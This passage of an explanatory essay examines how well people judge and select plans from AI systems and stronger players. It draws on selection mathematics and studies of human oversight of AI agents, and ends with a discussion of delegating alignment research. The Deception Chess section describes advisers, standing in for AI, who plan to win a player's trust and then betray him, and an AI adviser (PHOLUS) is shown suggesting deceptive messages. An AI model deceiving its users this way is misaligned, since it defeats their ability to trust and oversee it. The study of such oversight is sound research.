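where C is larger when the model rarely writes very good answers, and ε is the typical size of the scoring error. More answers make it likelier that a good one is among them, which shrinks the first term, but they also bring in more answers that the scorer badly overrates. Huang and colleagues proved that in some cases the loss really does grow like √n. They also found a remedy, which is to draw at random from the answers that score above a threshold, with better odds for higher scores. With a suitable threshold, quality never drops below a guaranteed level, however many answers the model writes. For the manager, this would mean choosing among several plans that look good instead of always taking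 the one that looks best.

Selection can also stop improving without any enormous errors. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) studied checkers that only accept or reject answers. Suppose 27% of answers are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. About 62% of the accepted answers are then right, and a longer list can't raise that figure because the checker doesn't rank the answers it accepts. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a model eventually produced at least one right answer for 98% of the problems, but the accuracy of taking its most common answer levelled off at about 43%.

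### Choosing in stages

A choice among eight plans carries three *bits* of information, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. It can therefore make any kind of outcome at most eight times as likely as a random pick would. If only one plan in 1,000 would keep frail patients in hospital until their relatives arrive, the manager will end up with such a plan at most 0.8% of the time, even if she recognises it at once.

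She could instead choose in stages. She picks one of eight general approaches, then one of eight ways to staff it, and so on through five stages, with the AI system writing each set of options to fit her earlier choices. Her five choices give 15 bits of selection, enough to pick one of 8^5 = 32,768 possible plans, though she reads only 40 options. If each option is a fifth as long as a whole plan, that is no more reading than eight whole plans.

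Suppose a plan's quality is the sum of five independent parts that vary equally. If the whole plan's quality has a standard deviation of 10, each part's is about 4.5. With ρ = 0.5, choosing once among eight whole plans gains 0.5 × 10 × 1.42 = 7.1 points. Choosing among eight options for each part gains about 3.2 points per part, or 15.9 in total. Choosing in stages more than doubles her gain, and would still gain more than a single choice if her accuracy about parts were as low as 0.23.

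Her accuracy about parts could well be that low, because the value of an early step often depends on later ones. Early discharge looks pointless until she knows who will prepare the medicines. Parts can also clash, for example when the best staffing option and the best discharge option need the same nurses at the same hour. Choosing in stages works best when the parts are fairly independent, or when each option comes with a believable account of what could follow it.

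The limit on bits also offers some protection against bad choices. According to *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026), the pressure from best-of-n selection grows only with the logarithm of n. For a broad class of heavy-tailed scores, it therefore avoids the severe failures that training a model on the same scores can cause. When a manager chooses once among eight plans, her choice can't change the outcome much, whether she judges well or badly. If she chooses at each of five stages, she can gain more, but her mistakes can also do more harm.

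### The cost of reading

Suppose the time the manager takes to read a plan is worth one point of quality. With ρ = 0.5 and σ = 10, the second plan she reads adds 2.8 points, the third 1.4 and the fourth 0.9, so she should stop at three. A perfect judge should read six, and a judge with ρ = 0.2 only two. Worse judges should read fewer plans because they gain less from each additional one.

She can do better by deciding after each plan whether to read another. Economists call this Pandora's box problem, in which a searcher gives up something to open each box and has to decide when to stop. If she can request plans one at a time, the best rule is to take the first that looks better than about 70. A plan that looks like a 70 is worth about 62.5 after shrinking. With this rule she reads 3.2 plans on average and gets 62.5 points after subtracting what she loses by reading, compared with 61.2 if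 she always reads three. Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi (2025), in *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization*, applied the idea to language models without assuming that the spread of quality is known in advance. Their method matched ordinary best-of-n selection with 15 to 35% fewer answers on average.

The manager can also use her reading time to study fewer plans more closely. Suppose she has ten hours, and doubling the time she spends on a plan halves the variance of her error. If one hour per plan gives her ρ = 0.5, she gains 7.7 points by reading ten plans for an hour each, 7.4 by reading five for two hours each, and 7.1 by reading twenty for half an hour each. The gain is much smaller only for extreme choices, such as spending five hours on each of two plans, which yields 4.5 points.

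More time helps only with errors that come from haste. Someone who makes an error because they lack knowledge will probably make it again on a second reading, and a colleague with the same training may make it too. Iyengar found this pattern among AI judges, where a third of the wrong answers to one set of mathematics problems fooled at least six of eight judges.

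## Experiments in which people judged plans from AI systems and stronger players

The manager's judging accuracy of ρ = 0.5 was an assumption. No experiment has measured ρ for someone in her position, but researchers have studied people judging plans for quiz questions, errands, board games and software. In several of these studies, people did better with someone else's plans than they probably would have done alone. Few of the studies compared the results with what the proposer would have delivered without the person's input, so it is harder to tell whether people's choices contributed to the improvement.

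### Choosing between two plans

The most direct test comes from Balepur, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *A Good Plan is Hard to Find*. They built Planorama, a website where 126 people answered 300 multi-step maths and trivia questions. For each question, a language model wrote two plans that listed the steps without giving away the answers. Most participants first read both plans and picked the one they thought would help them answer more quickly and accurately, or called it a tie. The site then gave them one of the two at random, and they followed it with a calculator or a search engine, so the researchers could also see how well people did with plans they had rejected.

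The study collected 5,584 comparisons and 4,388 attempts to carry out a plan. The researchers scored the plans by combining how often people answered correctly with how long they took. They adjusted for skill using item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a question's difficulty from the ability of the people answering it.

The plan that more participants preferred was also the more helpful one for 52.0% of maths questions and 55.7% of trivia questions, compared with 50% expected by chance. Under the formula that links ρ to choices between pairs, these figures correspond to a ρ of about 0.06 for maths and 0.18 for trivia. If the manager judged that poorly, choosing among ten plans would gain her about 1 point at the maths ρ or 2.7 points at the trivia ρ, compared with 7.7 at ρ = 0.5.

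These values of ρ are very rough. With 150 questions of each kind, chance could move either percentage up or down by about eight points. The researchers also counted ties as half right, which pulls the result towards 50%.

Noise in the scores matters more, because only eight or nine people, on average, tried each plan. If 70% of people succeed with one plan and 60% with the other, the better plan would score higher only about two-thirds of the time after nine attempts at each. If every pair were that close and the plans were scored on accuracy alone, a judge who matched the scores on 55.7% of questions would actually be picking the better plan about 67% of the time, which again gives ρ = 0.5. However, the 55.7% describes the combined vote of about ten people, who probably judge better together than one of them would alone.

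Participants did about as well with the plan they had preferred as with the one they had passed over. This result is harder to attribute to noise, because it pools attempts across many questions and so doesn't depend on knowing which plan in each pair was better. It suggests that letting people use the plan they picked would have helped them little.

Following an AI plan did seem to help. Participants who wrote their own plan instead were generally slower and less accurate, and people often did better with even the worse of two AI plans than with none. But participants decided when to opt out, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as being overconfident.

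AI judges did little better than the participants. GPT-4o picked the more helpful plan for 58.7% of maths questions and 56.3% of trivia questions, and six reward models scored between 51% and 60%. For trivia, the best way to predict which plan would help people more was to have an AI agent try both. The plan that worked better for the agent also worked better for people 62.7% of the time.

Balepur and colleagues read all 129 cases in which most participants had preferred the less helpful plan. Some plans had flaws that appeared only when people used them. One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. Participants preferred a plan that looked this up in a single search, but the search engine returned an irrelevant page for one person who tried it. The plan with two smaller searches worked every time.

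In other cases, the wording misled people. For a question about the film director Andrew Stanton's notable works, they preferred a plan to look for his "biggest box office hit" over one to look for his major films. Five people who followed the preferred plan ended up on the page for *John Carter*, the wrong answer.

Participants were also drawn to familiar methods. One maths question described a basketball player who scores 345 points in 15 games, with four free throws and five two-point shots in each game, and asked how many three-point shots she averages per game. Most participants preferred the plan that used totals for all 15 games and divided at the end. The other plan first found her average score per game, 345 / 15 = 23 points, then subtracted the 14 points from free throws and two-point shots. That left 9 points, or three three-point shots. Everyone who used the second plan got the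 answer right, compared with 30% of those who used the first. Both methods are correct, but the first involves bigger numbers and more chances to make a mistake.

This was typical. In 100 failed attempts the researchers examined, the most common cause was that someone carried out a correct step badly. One person, for example, counted six letters in "Jessica", which has seven. To predict which plan will help, a judge has to foresee mistakes like this, which the text of the plan doesn't reveal.

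People do much better when they have all the relevant information in writing. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) includes a small study in which participants read a description of a traveller and chose between two travel plans. One plan met the traveller's original request, while the other broke it, for example by costing more, but offered something extra. In two of the scenarios, participants chose the more expensive plan 15 out of 20 times when the extra was something the traveller cared about, and 1 out of 20 times when it was not. Overall, 34 of these 40 choices agreed with the traveller's stated priorities.

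The participants had to judge which plan fitted a set of preferences. They did not have to forecast anything, because the study took the description of each plan as true. The hospital manager makes this kind of judgement when she rejects the early-discharge plan because she won't send frail people home alone, but she is closer to the Planorama participants when she asks which plan will shorten waits the most.

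### Editing a plan before it runs

A judge who gets only one plan can still try to repair it. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people worked with an AI agent on six everyday tasks in a simulation. Three of the agent's six plans had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans before the agent carried them out. Independently of this, about half could check and correct each action as the agent took it.

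The table compares the two groups that let the agent carry out the plan, so editing is the only difference between them. The researchers rated plan quality from 1 to 5.

| Task | Quality of the agent's plan | Quality after editing | Correct results without editing | Correct results with editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make two currency exchanges | 2.0 | 2.3 | 0% | 10% |
| Repay a credit card | 3.0 | 2.9 | 78% | 66% |
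| Book a television repair | 3.0 | 2.7 | 44% | 36% |
| Change an alarm | 5.0 | 4.3 | 95% | 75% |
| Book return flights | 5.0 | 4.6 | 98% | 92% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0 | 4.7 | 6% | 3% |

The three sound plans already had top marks, so editing could only hurt them. The flawed plans are a fairer test, and editing improved only one of those. Editing had a statistically significant effect on results in only two tasks, helping with the currency exchanges and hurting with the alarm.

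The currency plan was flawed because it put both exchanges into one step. The agent performs one action per main step, so it always left out an exchange. Participants had learned this rule in a tutorial, and the editing screen had a button for splitting a step in two, but most of them still missed the problem. They knew what they wanted the agent to do but had trouble seeing how it would interpret the plan. The hospital manager could make the same mistake if software or another department carries out her plan.

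Participants also said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. Based on the published figures, an average of about 87% of those who could not edit the plans trusted the flawed ones, and about the same share trusted the sound ones. Across all participants, the correlation between trust in a plan and its quality was 0.056. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' clear structure made them look right even when they were wrong. One participant wrote that they had mostly left the plans alone because "they looked fine".

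Some of this trust was justified. The researchers counted trust in any plan rated below 5 as a mistake, but the flawed credit-card plan produced the right result 78% of the time when the agent ran it unaided. Trust in the currency plan was more clearly misplaced, since the plan never worked without editing and more than four in five of the people who could not edit it trusted it.

In the Japan task, checking the plan could not help because the plan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. Among people who could not edit the plan, those who could step in while the agent worked got a correct result 23% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could not. Over all six tasks, though, people who controlled both planning and execution did about as well as those who controlled neither, at 56% and 54%.

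The agent ran on GPT-3.5, an old model by 2025, and a better planner would make fewer such errors. The participants could also have set an alarm or booked a flight themselves, so the experiment shows how people oversee an agent on familiar tasks. A judge who doesn't understand the task might well do worse.

### Approving coding plans

*Human-In-the-Loop Software Development Agents* (Takerngsaksiri, Pasuksmit and colleagues, 2024) reports how often people approved AI plans outside the laboratory. Engineers at the software company Atlassian used HULA, an AI system that writes a plan for a programming task and then the code. They could edit the plan, ask for another or approve it. Over two months in 2024, HULA produced plans for 527 tasks, and engineers approved plans for 433 of them (82%).

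Only 13% of the approved plans led to code that became part of a product. HULA wrote code for 376 of the tasks, engineers submitted the code for 95 of them to colleagues for review, and 56 of those submissions went into a product. In a survey of 109 users, only 41% agreed that the planned changes accurately matched the task description, and 36% agreed that the changes matched how they would have done it.

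Engineers did not necessarily misjudge the other 87% of approved plans. HULA may have written bad code from good plans, and engineers may have approved plans just to see the result, which carried little risk because they could still throw the code away. An approval rate is therefore weak evidence of how well people judge plans unless someone also finds out how the rejected plans would have turned out.

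The ten practitioners whom Felder and colleagues interviewed often relied on this second chance. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or passing them through. One spent less than five minutes on a plan and then read the resulting code line by line. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the work or expected to inspect it later. This is sensible when mistakes are quick to fix, but they aren't always. One practitioner said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved half an hour during deployment. Another had confirmed so many requests from the agent that the response had become "Enter, Enter, Enter, yes, yes, yes".

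More careful reading would not have caught every problem. One practitioner's agent proposed a design that a network restriction made impossible, and the restriction was recorded only deep in another team's documentation. As with the pharmacy's opening hours, the plan left out a fact needed to judge it, but this time the person reading the plan did not happen to know that fact.

Felder and colleagues then tested Waypoint, their tool for reviewing plans, with 16 developers. Each developer planned two new features for a bookmark manager whose code they had never seen, one with Waypoint and one with a coding agent's ordinary plan mode. Reviewing and revising the plan took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 with plan mode. Developers were also more willing to let the agent carry out the Waypoint plan without further changes, rating their willingness 3.88 out of 5 compared with 3.38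 for plan mode. But they did not score significantly better on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan. Such a short quiz could have missed a real improvement, but the tool may also have increased their confidence more than their understanding.

The researchers then had AI agents implement all 32 plans and build the features another 16 times without a plan. Every version passed every test of the required behaviour, so by this measure the developers' review did not improve the agents' work. But the tests were incomplete. One version passed them all even though the agent had stopped before doing the web and mobile parts of its plan.

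The developers had more influence over things that the original task did not specify. One developer wanted deleted bookmarks to stay in the trash for 30 days, with the days remaining shown, and the agent built this. The researchers traced 51 such requests from the developers' reviews, through the accepted plans, to the finished code. Agents carried out 42 of them (31 of 33 with Waypoint and 11 of 18 with the ordinary plan mode). Most of the nine failures were tests or final checks that the agent agreed to but skipped.

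This is steering, because the software differs in ways the developers chose. They only had to know what they wanted, which did not require being better programmers than the agent. In many cases, reading the plan probably gave them the idea.

### Advice from stronger players

Games come closer to the manager's position, because the adviser is clearly better than the person taking the advice. In Diplomacy, a seven-player board game, everyone negotiates in private and then reveals their moves at the same time. In *Personalized Help for Optimizing Low-Skilled Users' Strategy*, Gu, Wongkamjan and colleagues (2024) turned CICERO, a strong Diplomacy-playing AI system, into an adviser called PHOLUS. It showed players the moves and messages CICERO would have chosen in their place. Each turn, the experimenters randomly gave a player advice on moves, advice on messages, both or neither.

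The novices had never played before and barely knew the rules. Players like this are often eliminated early, as three or four players usually are in each game. In the five games in which novices got both kinds of advice, only one player was eliminated. In the other four, the novices finished with more territory than they had started with. The researchers estimated with a statistical model that advised novices played about as well as experienced players.

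This is weak evidence because there were only 12 games and 41 players. The 1,070 turns are not independent, since a good move early in a game also helps later. The estimated effect of the advice was also small. A turn without advice was associated with a loss of about 0.05 points (one point is one scoring territory on the board), and advice on messages alone was associated with slightly worse results.

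The novices accepted only 32.6% of the advice on moves and 6.3% of the suggested messages, while experienced players accepted 6.4% and 3.4%. These figures probably understate the advice's influence, because the moves novices finally made matched about 70% of the suggested ones. Some of that overlap may come from PHOLUS adjusting its advice to moves the player had already entered.

The low figures for messages may reflect good judgement. Earlier research found that CICERO's moves were close to the best available but that people were still better at communicating. In one game, a player running Italy had taken Warsaw from Russia and expected to lose it on the next turn. PHOLUS suggested messages feigning ignorance about the attack. The player ignored them, asked Turkey for military support instead, and kept the city.

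This experiment cannot show how much the novices' choices contributed overall. Measuring that would require games in which PHOLUS's moves were played automatically for a novice. The nearest comparison is CICERO playing for itself, which won eight of the 12 games. But each game had only two to five human players, so CICERO presumably held about half the seats and would have won about six games if all players had been equally good.

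The adviser in Diplomacy was trying to help, but in the experiment reported in *Deception Chess*, two of a weak player's three stronger advisers secretly wanted him to lose. The organisers meant it as a small model of people taking advice from AI systems that might be lying. In the first game, the player, Alex, was rated roughly 800 to 900, his advisers were at about 1500 to 1600, and the organiser put the opposing chess program at 1200 to 1300. Alex won, although under the usual rating formula a player 400 points weaker than his opponent scores about 9% on average, counting a draw as half a win.

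Alex judged each suggested move by whether it would leave him better off than the alternatives, rather than trying to work out who was lying. He avoided positions that looked risky and took agreement among all three advisers as a strong sign that a move was good. His experience was what Leike's argument predicts. He wrote that the advisers suggested many moves he recognised as good but would not have considered, and that evaluating moves was much easier than coming up with them.

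But he judged the advisers badly, and at the end he put 70% on one of the liars being the honest one. This liar had planned to give good advice, win Alex's trust and betray him late in the game, but the chess program played so poorly that the chance never came. At one point, the honest adviser recommended an aggressive queen move. The liar made up a warning that the queen might get trapped, and Alex played something safer. Later computer analysis showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so the lie had saved him from a serious mistake.

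Alex's win therefore proves little about resisting deception. The result might have been different if the liars had started earlier or the program had held out longer. Alex also never played the same program without advice, and his rating was only an estimate.

The second game had a wider gap in skill. The player, Max, was new to chess, and his advisers were all rated about 1900 on Chess.com. On move 22, one of the liars told him to capture a rook. The honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder, but time was running out and Max took the rook. He lost his queen on the next move and the game 12 moves later. Afterwards, he said he was sure that the adviser who suggested the capture had been lying, though he may have become sure only after losing the queen.

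The wider gap also made honest advice harder to give. Max could follow lines of play only a move or two deep, so the advisers had to argue from general principles. The honest adviser struggled to show why his principles were better than the liars'. Max also got confused by chess notation and at least once played a move nobody had suggested.

The organiser thought this confusion, together with the short time limit, made the game a poor test. One reader disagreed, pointing out that people who rely on expert advice often misunderstand the basics, and that a good adviser should anticipate this. The same applies to the manager, who could misjudge the queue-rule plan because she misread a table, even if she would otherwise have judged it well.

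### How much the judges contributed

The studies give different answers for the judge's two baselines:

| Task | Did people do better than they would have alone? | Did their choices improve the result? |
|---|---|---|
| Maths and trivia | Probably, with almost any AI plan | Little, if at all |
| Travel plans for a described person | Not tested | Yes, if the aim is to fit stated preferences |
| Everyday tasks with an AI agent | Not tested | Sometimes: editing helped one task and hurt another |
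| New software features | Not tested | Not on the tests, but yes on the developers' own requests |
| Diplomacy | Probably, for novices | Unknown, apart from single decisions |
| Chess, first game | Probably | Perhaps, but there was only one game |
| Chess, second game | No sign of it | No, he made a losing move against honest advice |

The first chess game is the best example of someone playing above his own level through his choices, but it is only one game. In maths and trivia, the improvement came almost entirely from the AI systems that wrote the plans, so it counts toward μ in the selection formula. CICERO's moves clearly helped the Diplomacy novices a lot, but nobody has measured how much the novices added by rejecting some of those moves.

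The judges did best when they could see what mattered in the plan or already knew it, as with the traveller's priorities or the 30-day trash, and worst when the outcome depended on how another person or a machine would carry out the steps. These conditions may matter more than the size of the skill gap between judge and proposer. Planorama participants could have answered many of the questions unaided but still could not pick the better plan, while Alex could recognise moves that he would not have found.

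But the tasks differ in too many other ways to be sure. Chess players, for example, get quick feedback and often get another chance after a poor choice, while the Planorama participants got one plan and three minutes.

A better experiment would have three groups working on the same task: people on their own, people choosing among a proposer's plans, and people given the proposer's top-ranked plan. Each group would need about 1,500 attempts to distinguish a 65% success rate from a 60% one with reasonable reliability.

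A reader of the chess reports suggested a cheaper version with chess engines, which can be set to almost any strength and can play as many games as needed. A person would see moves from two engines without knowing which engine was stronger, choose which move to play, and play enough games to earn a rating. Her rating would approach the one she gets with the stronger engine alone if she chose well, and fall well short of it if she guessed. Repeating this with stronger and stronger pairs would show whether she can only guess beyond some level. The reader also wondered whether people might prefer the weaker engine's moves because they look more like their own.

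## Fields where judging a plan is as hard as making one

In some fields, a judge may do little better than guess even when the proposer is honest and the plans are easy to read. She may lack knowledge that the proposer has, and could then learn the subject or ask an expert. But sometimes the proposer does not know how well the plan will work either, and someone has to try it to find out.

### Needing the maker's knowledge

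Recognizing a grammatical sentence takes the same knowledge as writing one. In *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) argued that many skills are like this, so people who do a task badly also judge it badly. They gave 84 Cornell students a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later, students from the top and bottom quarters each graded five classmates' tests by estimating how many answers were right. The top quarter's estimates correlated on average at 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom quarter.

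These correlations are rough measures of ρ, the accuracy with which someone judges other people's work. A judge with a ρ of 0.66 picks the better of two tests about 73% of the time, and one with a ρ of 0.37 does so about 62% of the time. The difference between the correlations was barely statistically significant because only 36 students graded the tests. It still makes sense, since a student who thinks a wrong answer is right will also accept it on a classmate's test.

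Even the weaker students would have gained from choosing. They answered 9.2 questions correctly on average, compared with 13.3 for the whole class. If scores roughly followed a bell curve, the selection formula suggests that a weak student who handed in whichever of five classmates' tests looked best to her would have scored about 14.5. About one point of that gain comes from the choice and the rest from the classmates' better grammar. A top student would have picked a test scoring about 15.4, less than the 16.4 she scored on her own.

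The study is better known for how students rated themselves. Students in the bottom quarter scored around the 12th percentile on average but put themselves around the 62nd. This pattern became known as the Dunning–Kruger effect, but critics argue that statistics can produce it even if unskilled people judge themselves as well as anyone else does. Suppose everyone in a class guesses that they are at the 66th percentile. The bottom quarter, at about the 12th, overrate themselves by 54 points, and the top quarter, at about the 88th, underrate themselves by 22. Luck adds to the pattern, because bad luck on the test lowers a student's score but not her opinion of herself.

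In *Skill and self-knowledge*, McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022) tested 151 current and former university students on visual puzzles. They used one set to measure skill and another to measure performance and confidence, so that the same lucky or unlucky answers would not affect both. The weaker performers' confidence was a poorer guide to which of their answers were right, but relative to their skill at the puzzles, they judged their answers as efficiently as the stronger performers did. They were also, appropriately, less confident overall.

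This is more encouraging for the hospital manager than the popular claim that incompetent people cannot tell they are incompetent. She may judge the queue-rule plan badly because she knows little about queues, but she may also realise this and give her own opinion less weight. The criticism does not affect the grading experiment, which did not depend on how students rated their own ability.

People with less skill may also make poorer use of help. In *Knowing About Knowing* (2023), a study of people working with AI advice, less accurate participants relied on the advice less, and less appropriately, although they spent slightly longer on the task. But their low accuracy could also be a result of ignoring good advice.

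### Choosing among one's own ideas

Knowing what the maker knows does not guarantee a good choice. After brainstorming, people often choose among their own ideas. Rietzschel (2005), in *From Quantity to Quality*, asked 138 psychology students to list ways to improve teaching in their department and then pick the four best. Some worked in groups of three. Others worked alone, and Rietzschel pooled their lists in threes for comparison. A trained rater scored every idea for originality and feasibility.

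Earlier studies found that people who produce more ideas also produce more good ones, with correlations of 0.69 and 0.82. People who brainstorm alone usually produce more ideas than people in groups, so they should have better ones to choose from. In the version of their study published in 2006, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe found that people working alone did have more original ideas, but the ideas they chose were no better than the groups' choices, and selection was no better than chance. In a later paper, *Effects of Problem Scope and Creativity Instructions on Idea Generation and Selection*, the same researchers noted that studies have found no relation between the number of ideas people generate and the quality of those they select.

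Part of the problem may be that the students and the researchers wanted different things. Using hypnosis to improve students' concentration counted as a highly original idea, but a sensible student might well not choose it. In a 2010 experiment, the researchers found that people tended to choose feasible and desirable ideas over original ones. Asking them to choose creative ideas made their choices more creative but left them less satisfied. In *After the brainstorm*, Rietzschel, Nijstad and Stroebe (2009) concluded that people need the right selection criteria as well as good ideas.

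More thought does not always help either. Wronska (2020), in *People suck at recognizing creative ideas. Here's a way to overcome this*, recommends intuition over deliberation, citing a study that compared the two and found that only people who chose intuitively beat chance. If this holds for plans, giving the manager more time to read might not raise her accuracy as much as the selection model assumed. But these studies measured creativity, and an original plan for an emergency department may not shorten waits.

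### Checks with no shortcut

In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on teaching university mathematics, Osano (2026) calls a check *bounded* if it confirms an answer without redoing the work. For example, a student who cannot solve a differential equation can substitute someone else's solution into it and see whether the two sides match. But she has no such check for whether it was the right equation to solve. Osano argues that judging this takes about as much competence as doing the work, and often more, because believable mistakes are easier to avoid than to spot.

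Suppose a dish starts with 100 bacteria and their number doubles every hour. An exponential model predicts 800 after three hours. A logistic model, in which growth slows as the dish approaches its limit of 10,000, predicts about 750. A rough count at three hours could fit either model, but after ten hours the exponential model predicts 102,400 bacteria and the logistic model about 9,100. A student can check the arithmetic in both models and still not know which forecast to trust.

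Osano makes the same argument about proofs, citing research in which undergraduates often judged proofs by their format or use of symbols instead of their logic. Software can now check some proofs through a finite series of steps, where people used to rely on judgement. It can't check a biological prediction, such as whether bacteria will run out of food.

"Full competence" may be too strong a requirement, however. A laboratory technician who knows that the dish is small could reject the exponential forecast without being able to write either equation. The manager lacked the technique to write the early-discharge plan, but she noticed that the pharmacy opens too late for it, which its author had missed. Judging seems to require the maker's full knowledge mainly when the possible mistakes are in the technique.

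People can also recognise some kinds of quality that they cannot produce. Diners can tell that a meal is delicious without knowing how to cook it. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that people can judge much of alignment research, but accept that people judge writing reliably enough to train AI systems on their feedback. A likely reason is that the reader's response is part of what makes writing good. The manager's response to a plan likewise helps determine whether it is acceptable to her, but not whether it will shorten waits.

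### Judges who stop planning

If the manager always chooses among AI plans, she may slowly lose the knowledge she uses to judge them. Osano connects this worry to the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 work on the "ironies of automation". When a machine takes over routine work, the operator has to watch for failures but gets less practice at the work, and so becomes worse at spotting and handling them.

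Some evidence comes from a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues (2025) with nearly a thousand secondary-school mathematics students. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor did 48% better in practice sessions than students without one, but 17% worse on a later exam they took unaided. A second version of the tutor, which gave hints instead of answers, did not have this harmful effect.

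The experiment measured how well students solved problems, not how well they judged solutions, and it covered a short period. The students were also still learning, whereas the manager already has years of experience. Calculators did not cause the general collapse in mathematical ability that people feared. Osano thinks this was because students learned the basics first and calculators did only a narrow part of the work, whereas generative AI can attempt all of it.

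Osano advises doing a kind of work before delegating it, and then delegating only as much as one can check. But Osano leaves open whether doing the work is the only way to learn to check it. Perhaps the manager could learn as much by comparing old plans with their results. Some of her knowledge does not come from planning. If she stopped writing plans but kept walking around the building, she would still know when the pharmacy opens, but she would be more likely to forget how long a new rota takes to settle or how often forecast savings fail to appear.

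Making an occasional plan herself would give her practice and show how good her unaided plans still are. She needs to know this to tell whether the AI system's plans are an improvement.

### Plans that even experts misjudge

Software companies can test ideas by showing a new version to a random half of their users and the old version to the rest. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) reported that only about a third of the ideas tested improved the measure they were meant to improve. *The Surprising Power of Online Experiments* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) put the share at 10 to 20% for Google and for Microsoft's search engine Bing, where years of work had already used up many of the easy improvements.

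People at these companies thought each idea was worth building and testing. A low success rate could mean that they judged badly, but it could also mean that good ideas are rare. Suppose only 16% of all suggested ideas would help. If a judge with ρ = 0.5 tests the best-looking idea out of every ten, about 40% of the ideas she tests will help. To tell which explanation is right, a company would have to test some of the ideas it had rejected.

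In 2012, a Bing employee suggested a small change to how the site displayed ad headlines. Managers gave it a low priority, and more than six months passed before an engineer spent a few days building it and ran a test. According to Kohavi and Thomke, the change raised revenue by 12%, worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone.

In *Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, Milkman and colleagues (2021) tested how well people can forecast which plans will work. A megastudy tests many ideas at once on the same population. In this one, 30 scientists in small teams designed 54 four-week programmes to get members of an American gym chain to exercise more. The researchers tested the programmes on about 61,000 members. 45% of the programmes significantly increased gym visits while they ran, by between 9% and 27%. The most successful offered small rewards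 for coming back after a missed workout.

Independent forecasters, including public health professors and behavioural science practitioners, failed to predict which programmes would work best. This was hard partly because many programmes had similar effects, so chance alone could change their order. But someone who could fund only one programme would have had to choose from the same list, and the experts' advice would have helped her little.

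Expert opinion can also change once an idea has been carried out. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), researchers in language technology reviewed proposals without knowing whether a person or an AI system had written them, and rated the AI ideas as more novel. In a follow-up, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), the same team recruited 43 researchers to carry out randomly assigned ideas. Each spent more than 100 hours on the work and wrote a short paper, which other experts reviewed. Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas, and on many measures the human ideas ended up scoring higher.

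The optimizer's curse may explain some of this drop. The AI system had generated thousands of ideas per topic and kept those that an AI judge ranked highest, so it selected for ideas that looked good on paper. The final scores were still opinions, but by then the reviewers could see experimental results.

Developing an idea further can change how it compares with others. In an experiment by the organisational researcher Justin Berg, people ranked their own early ideas and then worked on them. ZME Science reports that other people's ratings agreed with the original rankings when the ideas had been developed only briefly, but that with more time, the idea first ranked second tended to end up as the most creative.

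A description of an idea contains some clues about how the idea will turn out. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked human experts and an AI system to predict which of two competing research ideas would do better on benchmarks. On ideas in language technology, the experts were right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The AI system was right 64.4% of the time, which corresponds roughly to ρ = 0.44. On a wider set of ideas, it reached 77%.

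The system could search earlier papers and had trained on about 6,000 pairs of ideas whose results were known. Leading models without that training did no better than chance, even with the same search tool. This suggests that the experts' problem was partly a lack of practice with feedback. A researcher may see only a few dozen of her own ideas through to a result in her career. The manager sees even fewer redesigns of an emergency department, so she has little chance to learn which kinds of plan succeed.

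### Policies that cannot be undone

In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued that public policy problems, unlike those in chess or mathematics, are "wicked", meaning tricky rather than evil. A wicked problem has no definitive statement, because each way of describing it already suggests a solution. For example, if a hospital has long waits because it is short of beds, it needs more beds or earlier discharges, but if the waits come from people who cannot get an appointment with a family doctor, the hospital itself may not need to change.

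Such problems also lack a final test, because the consequences of a policy continue for years and later ones can outweigh the early benefits. Planners cannot practise either. In Rittel and Webber's example, a city cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then easily correct it, because by the time the results are known, people have moved house and businesses have opened or closed.

Neither the judge nor the author of such a plan can learn by trial and error. Rittel and Webber argued that every wicked problem is essentially unique, so even an AI system that had read about every motorway ever built could not be certain that what worked elsewhere would work here. This seems overstated, since doctors learn from earlier cases even though every patient is different. Governments can make some policies easier to judge by introducing them in one district first. The hospital can likewise try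 the fast track for a fortnight, but it has no such way to test closing the emergency department and sending everyone to the next town.

### Alignment research as a disputed case

Whether people can safely delegate alignment research to AI depends in part on how hard that research is to judge. Leike assumed in his plan that judging it is much easier than doing it. Christiano placed it somewhere between mathematics, where recognising a good result is far easier than finding one, and fields where everything depends on complicated judgements. He added that strands of alignment work seem to differ a lot in this respect.

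Joe Carlsmith sorts the work in a similar way in *Can we safely automate alignment research*. The easiest research to judge aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score. Next is what he considers normal science, in which people run experiments, form hypotheses and test new predictions. He thinks people have a fairly good record of evaluating this kind of work, and that much alignment research belongs here. Conceptual research, such as arguments about new kinds of risk or the overall case that a system is safe, is harder to judge because neither experiments nor formal proofs can yet settle whether it is right. People can only evaluate it by thinking and arguing, which Carlsmith, himself a philosopher, considers a comparatively weak method.

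He is still hopeful, because experiments could improve how people judge conceptual work. For example, researchers could plant errors in philosophical arguments and measure how often people with AI assistance find them. If AI systems did large amounts of empirical research on methods like this, people might get better at evaluating conceptual work. Like Leike, he expects human experts to start by judging AI work at about their own level. He is less sure about larger gaps in knowledge, and doubts that any amount of assistance would let ordinary online workers evaluate a new piece of string theory.

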